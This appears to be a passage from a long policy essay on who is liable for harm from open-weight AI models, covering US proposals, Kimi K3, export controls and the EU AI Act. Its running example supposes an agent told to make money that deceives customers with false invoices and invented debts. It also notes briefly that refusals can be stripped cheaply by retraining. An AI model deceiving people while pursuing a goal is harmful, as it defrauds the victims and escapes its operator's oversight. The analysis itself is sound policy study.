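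The firm expects developers to win many cases on a motion to dismiss, before the fact-finding stage. It argues that this would protect start-ups that can't afford litigation. It also thinks developers would publish more models, since a developer who is liable for strangers' misuse has a good reason to restrict access. But victims may need the fact-finding stage to overcome the presumption. If a developer's own tests had shown that its model tended to lie when told to maximise sales, for instance, the evidence would be in the developer's files.

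a16z considers the objection that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. It accepts that developers are better placed than users to make a model safer, but answers that the changes needed to bring the risk near zero would make the model much less useful to everyone. The firm could have gone further on open-weight models. It grants its critics that users cannot rewrite a model's weights, which is true only of closed models. A person who has downloaded a model and stripped out its refusals has more control over it than the guide assumes, and the case for blaming the original developer is correspondingly weaker.

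The guide also proposes limiting what a developer pays once a court has found it liable. The firm wants several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who then has to recover the other defendants' shares from them. Each defendant ends up paying the same amount under both rules unless one of them has no money or can't be found. In that case, joint and several liability makes the remaining defendants cover the missing share, while several liability leaves the victim to bear it.

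In the running example, the victims lose $1 million and the operator owns $50,000. Suppose that where the developer is liable at all, the court puts 80% of the fault on the operator and 20% on the developer. (These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that a court would assign a share to someone nobody can name.)

| | Operator found | Operator unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption stands | Operator pays $50,000; victims lose $950,000 | Nobody pays; victims lose $1 million |
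| Presumption overcome, several liability | Operator pays $50,000 and developer $200,000; victims lose $750,000 | Developer pays $200,000; victims lose $800,000 |
| Presumption overcome, joint and several liability | Operator pays $50,000 and developer $950,000; victims lose nothing | Developer pays $1 million; victims lose nothing |

The outcome in the last row is hard on a developer who was one-fifth at fault and may have earned nothing from a model it gave away. a16z has a point that a few such judgments could put a small company out of business. But several liability spares the developer at the expense of the victims, who were not at fault. The firm also suggests that lawmakers consider caps on damages. A cap of $100,000 on the developer's payment would halve what it pays in the middle row and change nothing for the operator, who has already run out of money.

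Another suggestion is a statute of repose, which bars claims after a fixed period from a product's commercial release, even if the harm comes later. This fits open-weight models badly because old copies stay in circulation. If the period were five years and an operator downloaded a copy in the sixth year to commit fraud, the victims would already have lost their claim against the developer. a16z takes these limits partly from the US programme for vaccine injuries. That programme also pays injured people from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. The guide does not propose such a fund for AI, although a fund would be most useful when nobody can find the operator.

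It is also unclear whether the presumption would apply to this fraud, because the operator asked for money, not fraud. On a broad reading, the operator is presumed liable for everything the agent did, since all of it was a response to the operator's instruction. On a narrow reading, a "prompted output" is something the user requested, and the false invoices don't qualify. a16z does not define the term, but it justifies the presumption by referring to people who use AI "to engage in illegal behavior or generate unlawful content". This describes people who set out to break the law, which favours the narrow reading.

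If the narrow reading is right, the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. They could argue that the operator should have supervised the agent, or that the developer should have foreseen the fraud. The developer would reply that it could not foresee what a stranger would do with a copy, perhaps after retraining it. a16z wants any statutory duty limited to harm that developers could reasonably have anticipated. The broad reading is better for the victims in one respect, because it makes clear that someone who starts an agent is responsible for what it does. An operator who knew this might supervise the agent more closely. But the victims would still recover at most $50,000, and only if someone identified the operator.

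### The White House framework

The administration adopted much of this position on March 20, 2026. White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a set of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force of its own. It calls for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would no longer be able to regulate AI development, which the administration calls "inherently interstate" and a matter of foreign policy and national security. Nor could they penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States would keep:

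- laws of general application that they enforce against developers and users, including laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers
- zoning laws that determine where companies may put AI infrastructure
- rules on the state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public education.

In its recommendations on children, the White House also says that states should be able to enforce general bans on child sexual abuse material even when the material is AI-generated.

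The framework would restrict some use-based regulation as well. Under it, states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Earning money online is lawful without AI, so a state that required people to register money-making agents, or to approve each invoice an agent sends, might have to show that the burden was justified. The state could still prosecute any fraud afterwards. The framework would therefore leave states much more room to punish users after harm occurs than to impose rules on them beforehand.

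It is unclear how far the clause on third parties would protect developers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) interprets it as protecting them from private lawsuits as well as state penalties, but suggests that they may remain liable where the model did not function as designed. The agent's fraud could be such a case. The clause also covers only a third party's unlawful conduct, and an operator who intended no crime may not have committed one. The developer would presumably answer that the operator was at least negligent. Neither side could be sure of winning, so developers might still face the litigation that the clause is meant to spare them.

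States might instead require companies to design their products safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* cites California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. The institute notes that the White House itself recommends such design duties, including age checks on services that minors are likely to use. These duties suit companies that run chatbots for the public, but not private individuals who assemble their own agents at home.

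Critics objected mainly that the framework required too little of companies. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said it lacked "strong accountability for AI companies", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). This objection is more serious for open-weight models, because when the operator is anonymous, the developer may be the only defendant the victims can name. The framework would protect the developer from state penalties but would not make the operator easier to find.

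Supporters could reply that American law already treats websites similarly. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. The law firm Proskauer observes that the White House proposal takes a different legal form but would serve a similar purpose. However, a website often has records of the user who posted something, and a court can order it to hand them over. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records of the people running it, so a victim who gives up the claim against the developer gets no help in finding the operator.

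The White House recommends more law enforcement against AI-enabled impersonation scams and fraud aimed at vulnerable people, such as the elderly, but gives no budget or target. a16z is more candid about how much depends on enforcement. It warns in its guide that without the capacity to enforce them, "liability rules become paper tigers", and that gaps in enforcement will increase the temptation to regulate development, because officials can verify compliance more easily than they can prosecute harmful conduct. On Shavell's account, however, that ease is a good reason to regulate.

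More investigators would help where a bank account or rented server leads to the operator and nobody has had time to follow it up, but less where the operator has left no such trail. Neither a16z nor the White House offers evidence that training and staff could increase captures more than tenfold, the rise needed for deterrence by the earlier calculation.

### What Congress did with it

Congress had enacted no law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. The Senate had rejected a broader proposal on July 1, 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

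The administration then issued an executive order in December 2025, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. The administration also pressured state legislators, telling the majority leader of Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state house committee supported the bill, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

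House Republican leaders endorsed the March framework at once, although any bill was likely to need Democratic votes in the Senate. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Two days before the White House published its recommendations, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a draft bill that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that her draft also departed from the framework on developers' liability and would repeal Section 230.

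On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the 269-page Great American AI Act. It used the distinction between use and development to divide regulation between the states and the federal government. For three years, states would be barred from regulating how companies build models, but they could still regulate how models are used. Federal rules would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

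The draft also included tougher criminal penalties for fraud committed with AI. These might deter someone who was planning a fraud and thought they would probably be caught, but not an operator who didn't expect any fraud.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court. They had reason to worry, because the line between building a model and using it is not always clear. For example, a state might require every agent to carry an identifier so that victims could trace it. This would look like a rule on use if the operator had to add the identifier, but like a rule on development if the company that trained the model had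 to build it in. An anonymous operator would find the second version harder to evade, though retraining might still remove the identifier. But the draft would probably have stopped states from adopting that version.

The sponsors later split most of the draft into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules for developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53, and would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that states would keep their general laws and their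 rules for deployers and users. This limit on states is considerably narrower than the one in the White House proposal because it does not cover liability for what other people do with a model.

Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But in November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that takes office in January 2027, and Trahan published a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

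*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes how the disagreement continued at a conference in Washington on December 1. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, the states would handle the agent in the running example. But an agent on a home computer in Utah can defraud people in all fifty states, and the police in each state may see only a few small losses and an email address.

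## Kimi K3 and the reach of rules on release

When critics say that the police will never find the operator, opponents of release rules can fairly reply that rules on developers can't reach everyone either. A company in China can publish a model that people in every American state download the same afternoon. Their best example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Even if California had enacted SB 1047 in its strictest form, the state would have had no practical way to make Moonshot test the model before releasing it.

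### What Moonshot published

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 as a service on its own machines. Demand exceeded its computing capacity, and within two days it had stopped taking new subscriptions (Liu 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3*). On July 27 it put the weights on Hugging Face, where they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's accompanying description, *Kimi K3*, says the model uses only 104 billion of them at a time, because it sends each token to 16 of its 896 specialised parts. This saves computation, but the machine running the model still has to keep all the parts available.

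K3's licence lets people use, alter and republish the model, with a few commercial conditions. The most important is that a business selling access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Webster and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. A private operator falls below it and can run an agent on K3 without Moonshot learning of it.

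### How capable it is

By Moonshot's own figures, K3 comes close to the best American closed models of that month and sometimes beats them. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Moonshot reports a score of 91.2 for K3, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Government testers were less impressed by K3's hacking ability, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested before the weights came out. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in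 one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

The testers call these results preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, whereas ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone who hosts the model can get around them, as CAISI observed of GLM-5.2. For a criminal choosing a tool, the gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

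Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, before K3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. This overall gap matters little for the agent in the running example, because a considerably weaker model could probably write its emails and send its invoices.

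### Who can run it unseen

Few people can run K3 at home. Thunder Compute, which rents out computing power and so has an interest in saying this, says that the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory and that no consumer machine or workstation can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for serving the model to customers. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists only the company's Blackwell chips, made for data centres, as supported hardware.

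Most operators who want K3 will therefore have to rent a cluster or buy access from a company that hosts the model. Willison counted seven such companies on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared. Operators leave a customer record either way, and a hosting company can also see their requests. An operator who uses a hosting company is about as visible as a customer of a closed model, if the host checks those requests. The largest open-weight models thus bring back a third party that the law could require to keep records, though a host abroad may be no easier to reach than Moonshot.

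The hardware needed to run K3 is less of a barrier than it seems. In January 2026 a user, Alex Cheema, posted that he was running an earlier Kimi model, with one trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Alpha Insights, which relays his post, gives the speed as 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Four such machines would in theory have enough memory for K3. They would run it slowly, since K3 uses about three times as many parameters for each token as the earlier model, but an agent working overnight doesn't need to be fast.

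Smaller models need much less hardware. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which works offline on a well-equipped Mac, and Google's Gemma 4, which has versions built for consumer hardware. The cost of hardware therefore gives some protection against crimes that need the most capable models, such as breaking into a company's network, but very little against email fraud.

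### What Washington could do about it

American officials complained more about how Moonshot had made K3 than about what people might do with it. They and Anthropic accused the company of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which Moonshot denied. A White House official also said Moonshot had used Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped but accounts for only part of the result.

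If Moonshot depended on American chips and models, as it is accused of doing, the United States can slow down a foreign developer without help from Chinese courts by controlling access to what the developer needs. If Moonshot didn't depend on them, the United States has much less to control.

Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the US government threatened sanctions. Officials and commentators have discussed several other measures, which would restrict different parties.

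| Measure | What it would restrict | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Americans' business with the company | None, unless the holder needs an agreement with Moonshot |
| Commerce Department order blocking transactions with a "foreign adversary" company | Much the same dealings | The same |
| Placing Moonshot on the Entity List | Its purchases of American chips and technology | None |
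| Export controls on weights | Americans sending their own models abroad | None |
| Ban on hosting or using the model | Anyone running it in the United States | They become illegal but go on working |

The first two require some business dealing that the government can forbid. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the plain use of published weights, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. But by asking large hosts to sign contracts and probably share revenue, Moonshot has created agreements that the American government could block. Blocking them would put K3 out of reach of many operators who can't run it themselves, at least through American hosts, but it wouldn't stop someone from running the model on four Macs.

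Export controls show the difference between closed and open models most clearly. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar letter to Moonshot could not switch off K3. An earlier American rule, from January 2025, controlled the export of some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Export controls also target foreigners, so they would do little about an operator in Ohio. Just Security makes this point about domestic misuse and adds that controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access.

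A ban on using K3 would remove it from American hosting services and most offices, so Semafor's *View: It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* overstates the case when it calls enforcing a ban futile. But an anonymous operator could ignore a ban as easily as a duty to register, and the first people to stop using K3 would be those least likely to commit fraud with it.

By the end of November 2026, the government had acted mainly against alleged theft and Chinese access to chips. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. On October 19 it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). On November 23 it added a Singaporean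 subsidiary of Alibaba and seven other firms in South-East Asia to the Entity List, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

The broadest measure came on November 16. It requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's framework of January 2025. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for serving K3, about a fifth of that limit, so the rule constrains training the next large model rather than running K3. None of these measures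 makes it unlawful for an American to download K3 and run an agent on it in December 2026.

### The industry's letter and the replies

On July 24, three days before the weights came out, technology companies published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. Some of them have money at stake, most plainly Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open-weight models.

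The letter argues against prohibition, but admits that nobody can recall weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had made the first of these points a year earlier, but the admission is more persuasive coming from companies that oppose restrictions. The difficulty of tracing altered versions also makes it harder to rely on punishing misuse instead, because a copy that investigators can't trace won't help them find its operator.

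Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the letter in opposing bans, which it calls a terrible idea, but says the campaign did not rule out a duty to reduce foreseeable risks, which developers of open-weight models could share with other developers. This seems right for American companies. Requiring a company to test a model and withhold it only if the results are bad is much less restrictive than a ban, and most of the letter's arguments against bans don't apply to it. Moonshot, however, would be free to ignore the duty.

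An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models anyway, so shutting down American ones would send them to Chinese developers. ICLE's *Open Models, Closed Minds* recommends having a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely, and dropping export controls that don't work.

Anthropic's public complaint against Moonshot was about copying. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic said other parties were still trying to distil its models on an industrial scale. It responded with technical measures, including one that stops users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2026) has a wider concern. In his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, he contrasts a "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless" one of open models and warns that the gap between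 them is shrinking. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from rules that burdened open ones, which is a reason to check Clark's claim. The government tests support part of it, since K3 was well behind the closed models but clearly ahead of the previous best open one.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American rule on release might also fail in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means making people get permission before they speak. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if publishing them is speech.

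The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as something like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included putting it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. The panel found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and provided neither firm deadlines nor adequate court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court made a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court also held that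 the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

Model weights fit these cases awkwardly. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how the encryption works, but nobody can learn much from reading 2.8 trillion numbers. This makes weights look more like a machine than an essay. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is a normal way of communicating in science. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers weights and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections however courts eventually rule.

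*Bernstein* suggests that such protections would consist of written criteria that limit officials' discretion, a short deadline for the decision, and quick review by a judge. A scheme would be far easier to defend if officials had to decide only whether a model could give serious help with mass killing, and to do so within weeks, than if they had to decide whether it was "safe". But testing a large model takes time, so a deadline could force officials to decide before they knew enough.

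Moonshot, a Chinese company acting abroad, may have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to read or republish what it releases do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If model weights are speech, a ban on downloading K3 would face a similar objection. An advantage of punishing use is that a law against fraud would not face this objection.

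### What each kind of rule misses

A rule on use that misses some operators can still penalize the others. If the police catch 2% of them, those 2% face a penalty, though the other 98% do whatever harm they were going to do. A rule on release that misses even one capable developer may prevent none of the harm. Suppose that five companies in the world can train a model of a certain ability and that an American rule binds three of them. Once either of the other two publishes its weights, every operator can have the model, including operators in the United States, so binding three of the five companies doesn't prevent three-fifths of the harm.

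The rule can delay that moment, but whether the delay is worth anything depends on which release the rule stops. When K3 came out, the strongest open-weight models at hacking were Chinese. Opponents of release rules are right that stopping an American company from publishing a weaker model would have gained no time and would have taken a choice away from honest users.

Their argument is weaker for models like the best closed ones in the government tests, which could take control of the target in about half the cases, while K3 never could. If an American company had published the weights of one of those models in July, no foreign release would have matched it yet. Estimates by Epoch and Mowshowitz suggest that a rule preventing publication would have kept such abilities from anonymous users for perhaps four to six months. Chip controls might extend that delay if Chinese developers need the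 chips as much as Washington believes.

Defenders can use those months. Clark quotes AISI's view that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without safeguards. If a software company learns of a flaw and repairs it in that time, attackers using a later model have fewer flaws to exploit, so the delay permanently prevents some harm. But small firms that never update their software gain little from it.

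Fraud is different because there is no flaw to repair. Banks might use the delay to build better checks on unusual payments, but a persuasive false invoice will still fool some people in May. The rule would spare people who would have lost money between January and May, which is worthwhile, but people already have models on their laptops that can write such invoices. The delay would also apply to every legitimate user. A hospital that wanted to run a new model on its own premises in January would have to wait until May, and might then get it from a Chinese company.

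## The European Union's move from rules on uses to rules on models

The European Union began with roughly the kind of law that Howard and a16z recommend. In April 2021 the Commission, the Union's executive, proposed an AI Act that regulated AI systems according to their intended use and did not regulate the models inside them. By the time the Act became law in 2024, legislators had added a chapter on models, including open-weight ones. Even so, the Act does little to restrict a private person who downloads a model and tells it to make money.

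### Why rules on use were not enough

The 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These were safety components of regulated products like medical devices, and systems for sensitive tasks like choosing job applicants or grading exams. Chatbots and deepfakes had to be disclosed. The proposal put no new duties on other systems, which the European Commission estimated would be 85% of all AI systems.

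Such a scheme works well when a product has a definite purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows how its customers will use it and can test it on job applications. A language model can rank applicants, write a poem or draft an invoice, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses. If the law went by the developer's stated purpose, the developer could escape the rules by stating a harmless one, but if it went by everything the model could do, every large model would be high-risk. A firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would also have to vouch for a system whose most important part it had not trained.

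OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem hard to ignore. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the Act that December 6. The European Parliament followed in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules on models until the last weeks. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the risk lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology, much as a16z later would in Washington, and that codes of conduct would be enough for the models. The final Act does include binding rules on models, although it lets developers show compliance by following a code of practice.

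### Two levels of duty

The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the market a "provider". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

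Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. A provider whose model reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

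The code of practice spells these duties out. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a provider that follows the code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must test the model both in conversation and as part of an agent with tools, and restrict or withhold deployment if the risk is unacceptable. Providers may comply in another way, but the code comes close to the condition on release in the bill that Newsom vetoed. It also raises Howard's objection again, because several of the safeguards it mentions, such as access controls, stop working once the weights are public.

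### What open-source developers are excused from

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act, a provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its architecture and use, does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data. An open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold therefore has duties to authors and publishers under this chapter, but none concerning fraud.

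The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk (Recital 104 of the Act). The European Commission says that a model also doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use, requires extra permission above a certain number of users or makes people buy a separate licence for particular uses. A developer may still verify users or forbid especially dangerous applications, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

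Kimi K3 probably fails on both counts. Its licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. As for size, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. With 104 billion parameters in use at a time, K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, not much more than the 13 trillion attributed to GPT-4. The Act applies to Moonshot regardless of its location because it covers anyone who puts a model on the Union's market, including by uploading it to a public site for download.

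So the Union has a rule that expressly binds Chinese developers, which California would have lacked in practice, but enforcing it is harder. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw a model from the market. These penalties matter to a company that wants European customers, but copies already on private machines would keep working after a withdrawal, as they would under American sanctions.

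A developer might also try to avoid the Act by excluding the Union in its licence. Under the guidelines, if the developer has clearly ruled out European use, a downstream actor who obtains the model outside the Union and later builds it into a system inside it becomes the model's provider. Read literally, this could make somebody with a home computer responsible for assessing the systemic risk of a model that a large company trained, though enforcement seems very unlikely.

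### When an altered model gets a new provider

Someone who alters a model can also become its provider, but under the European Commission's guidelines the alteration must normally use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few alterations reach this threshold today. Those whose alterations do must document only their changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case they also take on the systemic-risk duties.

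Dolphin, the retrained version of Qwen that Howard described, took about 0.03% of the original training time, roughly a thousandth of what the guidelines require. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous alterations are among the cheapest. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. (They did this to a closed model, through OpenAI's own retraining service, so the weakness isn't peculiar to open ones.)

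A volunteer who publishes a model with its refusals removed probably falls outside the Act's rules on models for a second reason. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers is doing this, but a volunteer who uploads a copy for fun probably isn't.

That leaves the original developer, whose duties concern the model it published. The guidelines say the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large alteration will change the model's systemic risk. This suggests it should foresee the effects of small alterations, including the removal of refusals, but the guidelines don't say so directly. SB 1047 was clearer, since it told developers to account for such changes in their tests.

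### The agent at home

Suppose the operator in the running example lives in Lyon. The Act's rules on use apply to "deployers", which Article 3 defines as people or bodies that use an AI system under their authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*) also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is purely personal and non-professional.

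The operator might claim this exclusion because they have no company, employees or office, but the agent is meant to earn money from strangers, which is not a purely personal purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in *Kamenova* (2018), a consumer law case about a woman with eight advertisements on a sales website. It held that hoping for a profit did not by itself make her a trader, and told the national court to consider factors such as how organised and regular the selling was. By that standard, the exclusion would probably cover an agent told to sell one old bicycle and stop, but probably not one that opens a shop and writes to thousands of people every night.

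The maximizing agent is therefore likely to make its operator a deployer. This is awkward because the agent decides how much business it does. It could grow from an experiment into a regular trade over a weekend, before the operator has looked at it.

The operator may also be a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a person who develops an AI system and then uses it is both its provider and its deployer. Connecting a model to some tools may count as developing a system. A provider must put the system into service under its own name, so an anonymous operator might dispute being one. The exclusion for personal activity removes only deployers' duties, so someone whose use counts as personal could still have to meet a provider's duties.

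Few duties would follow, however, because most of the Act's rules for deployers concern high-risk systems, and earning money is not on the list of high-risk purposes. The agent could still do something on the list, such as screening applicants when hiring freelancers. Gardhouse and colleagues also report that draft guidelines of May 2026 would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A person who assembles an agent for their own use writes none of these, so on a literal reading the agent could be high-risk. The operator could answer that the agent's only purpose was to make money.

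Two other rules are more likely to apply. Article 50 requires the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who knew this might check an invoice more carefully. But the disclosure doesn't identify who operates the system, and someone who has tried to stay anonymous is unlikely to include it.

The other is the ban in Article 5 on AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause significant harm. It covers systems that distort people's behaviour either as their objective or as their effect, so it could reach an operator who lacked the intent that fraud law requires. If the agent invents debts and frightens pensioners into paying them, the operator may have broken the ban without wanting anyone to be deceived. But the ban applies to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a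 court would have to decide whose purpose counts when a program chose the technique. The harm must also be significant, so a false shop that takes $3 from each of ten thousand customers might escape the ban. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million, or a share of a company's turnover, but this operator has only $50,000.

### Who would enforce this

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out how the authorities divide supervision. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems built on such a model by its developer or another company in the same group. National authorities still supervise other deployers. In the running example, the AI Office would deal with the model's developer, a French market surveillance authority with the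 missing disclosure, and the police with the fraud.

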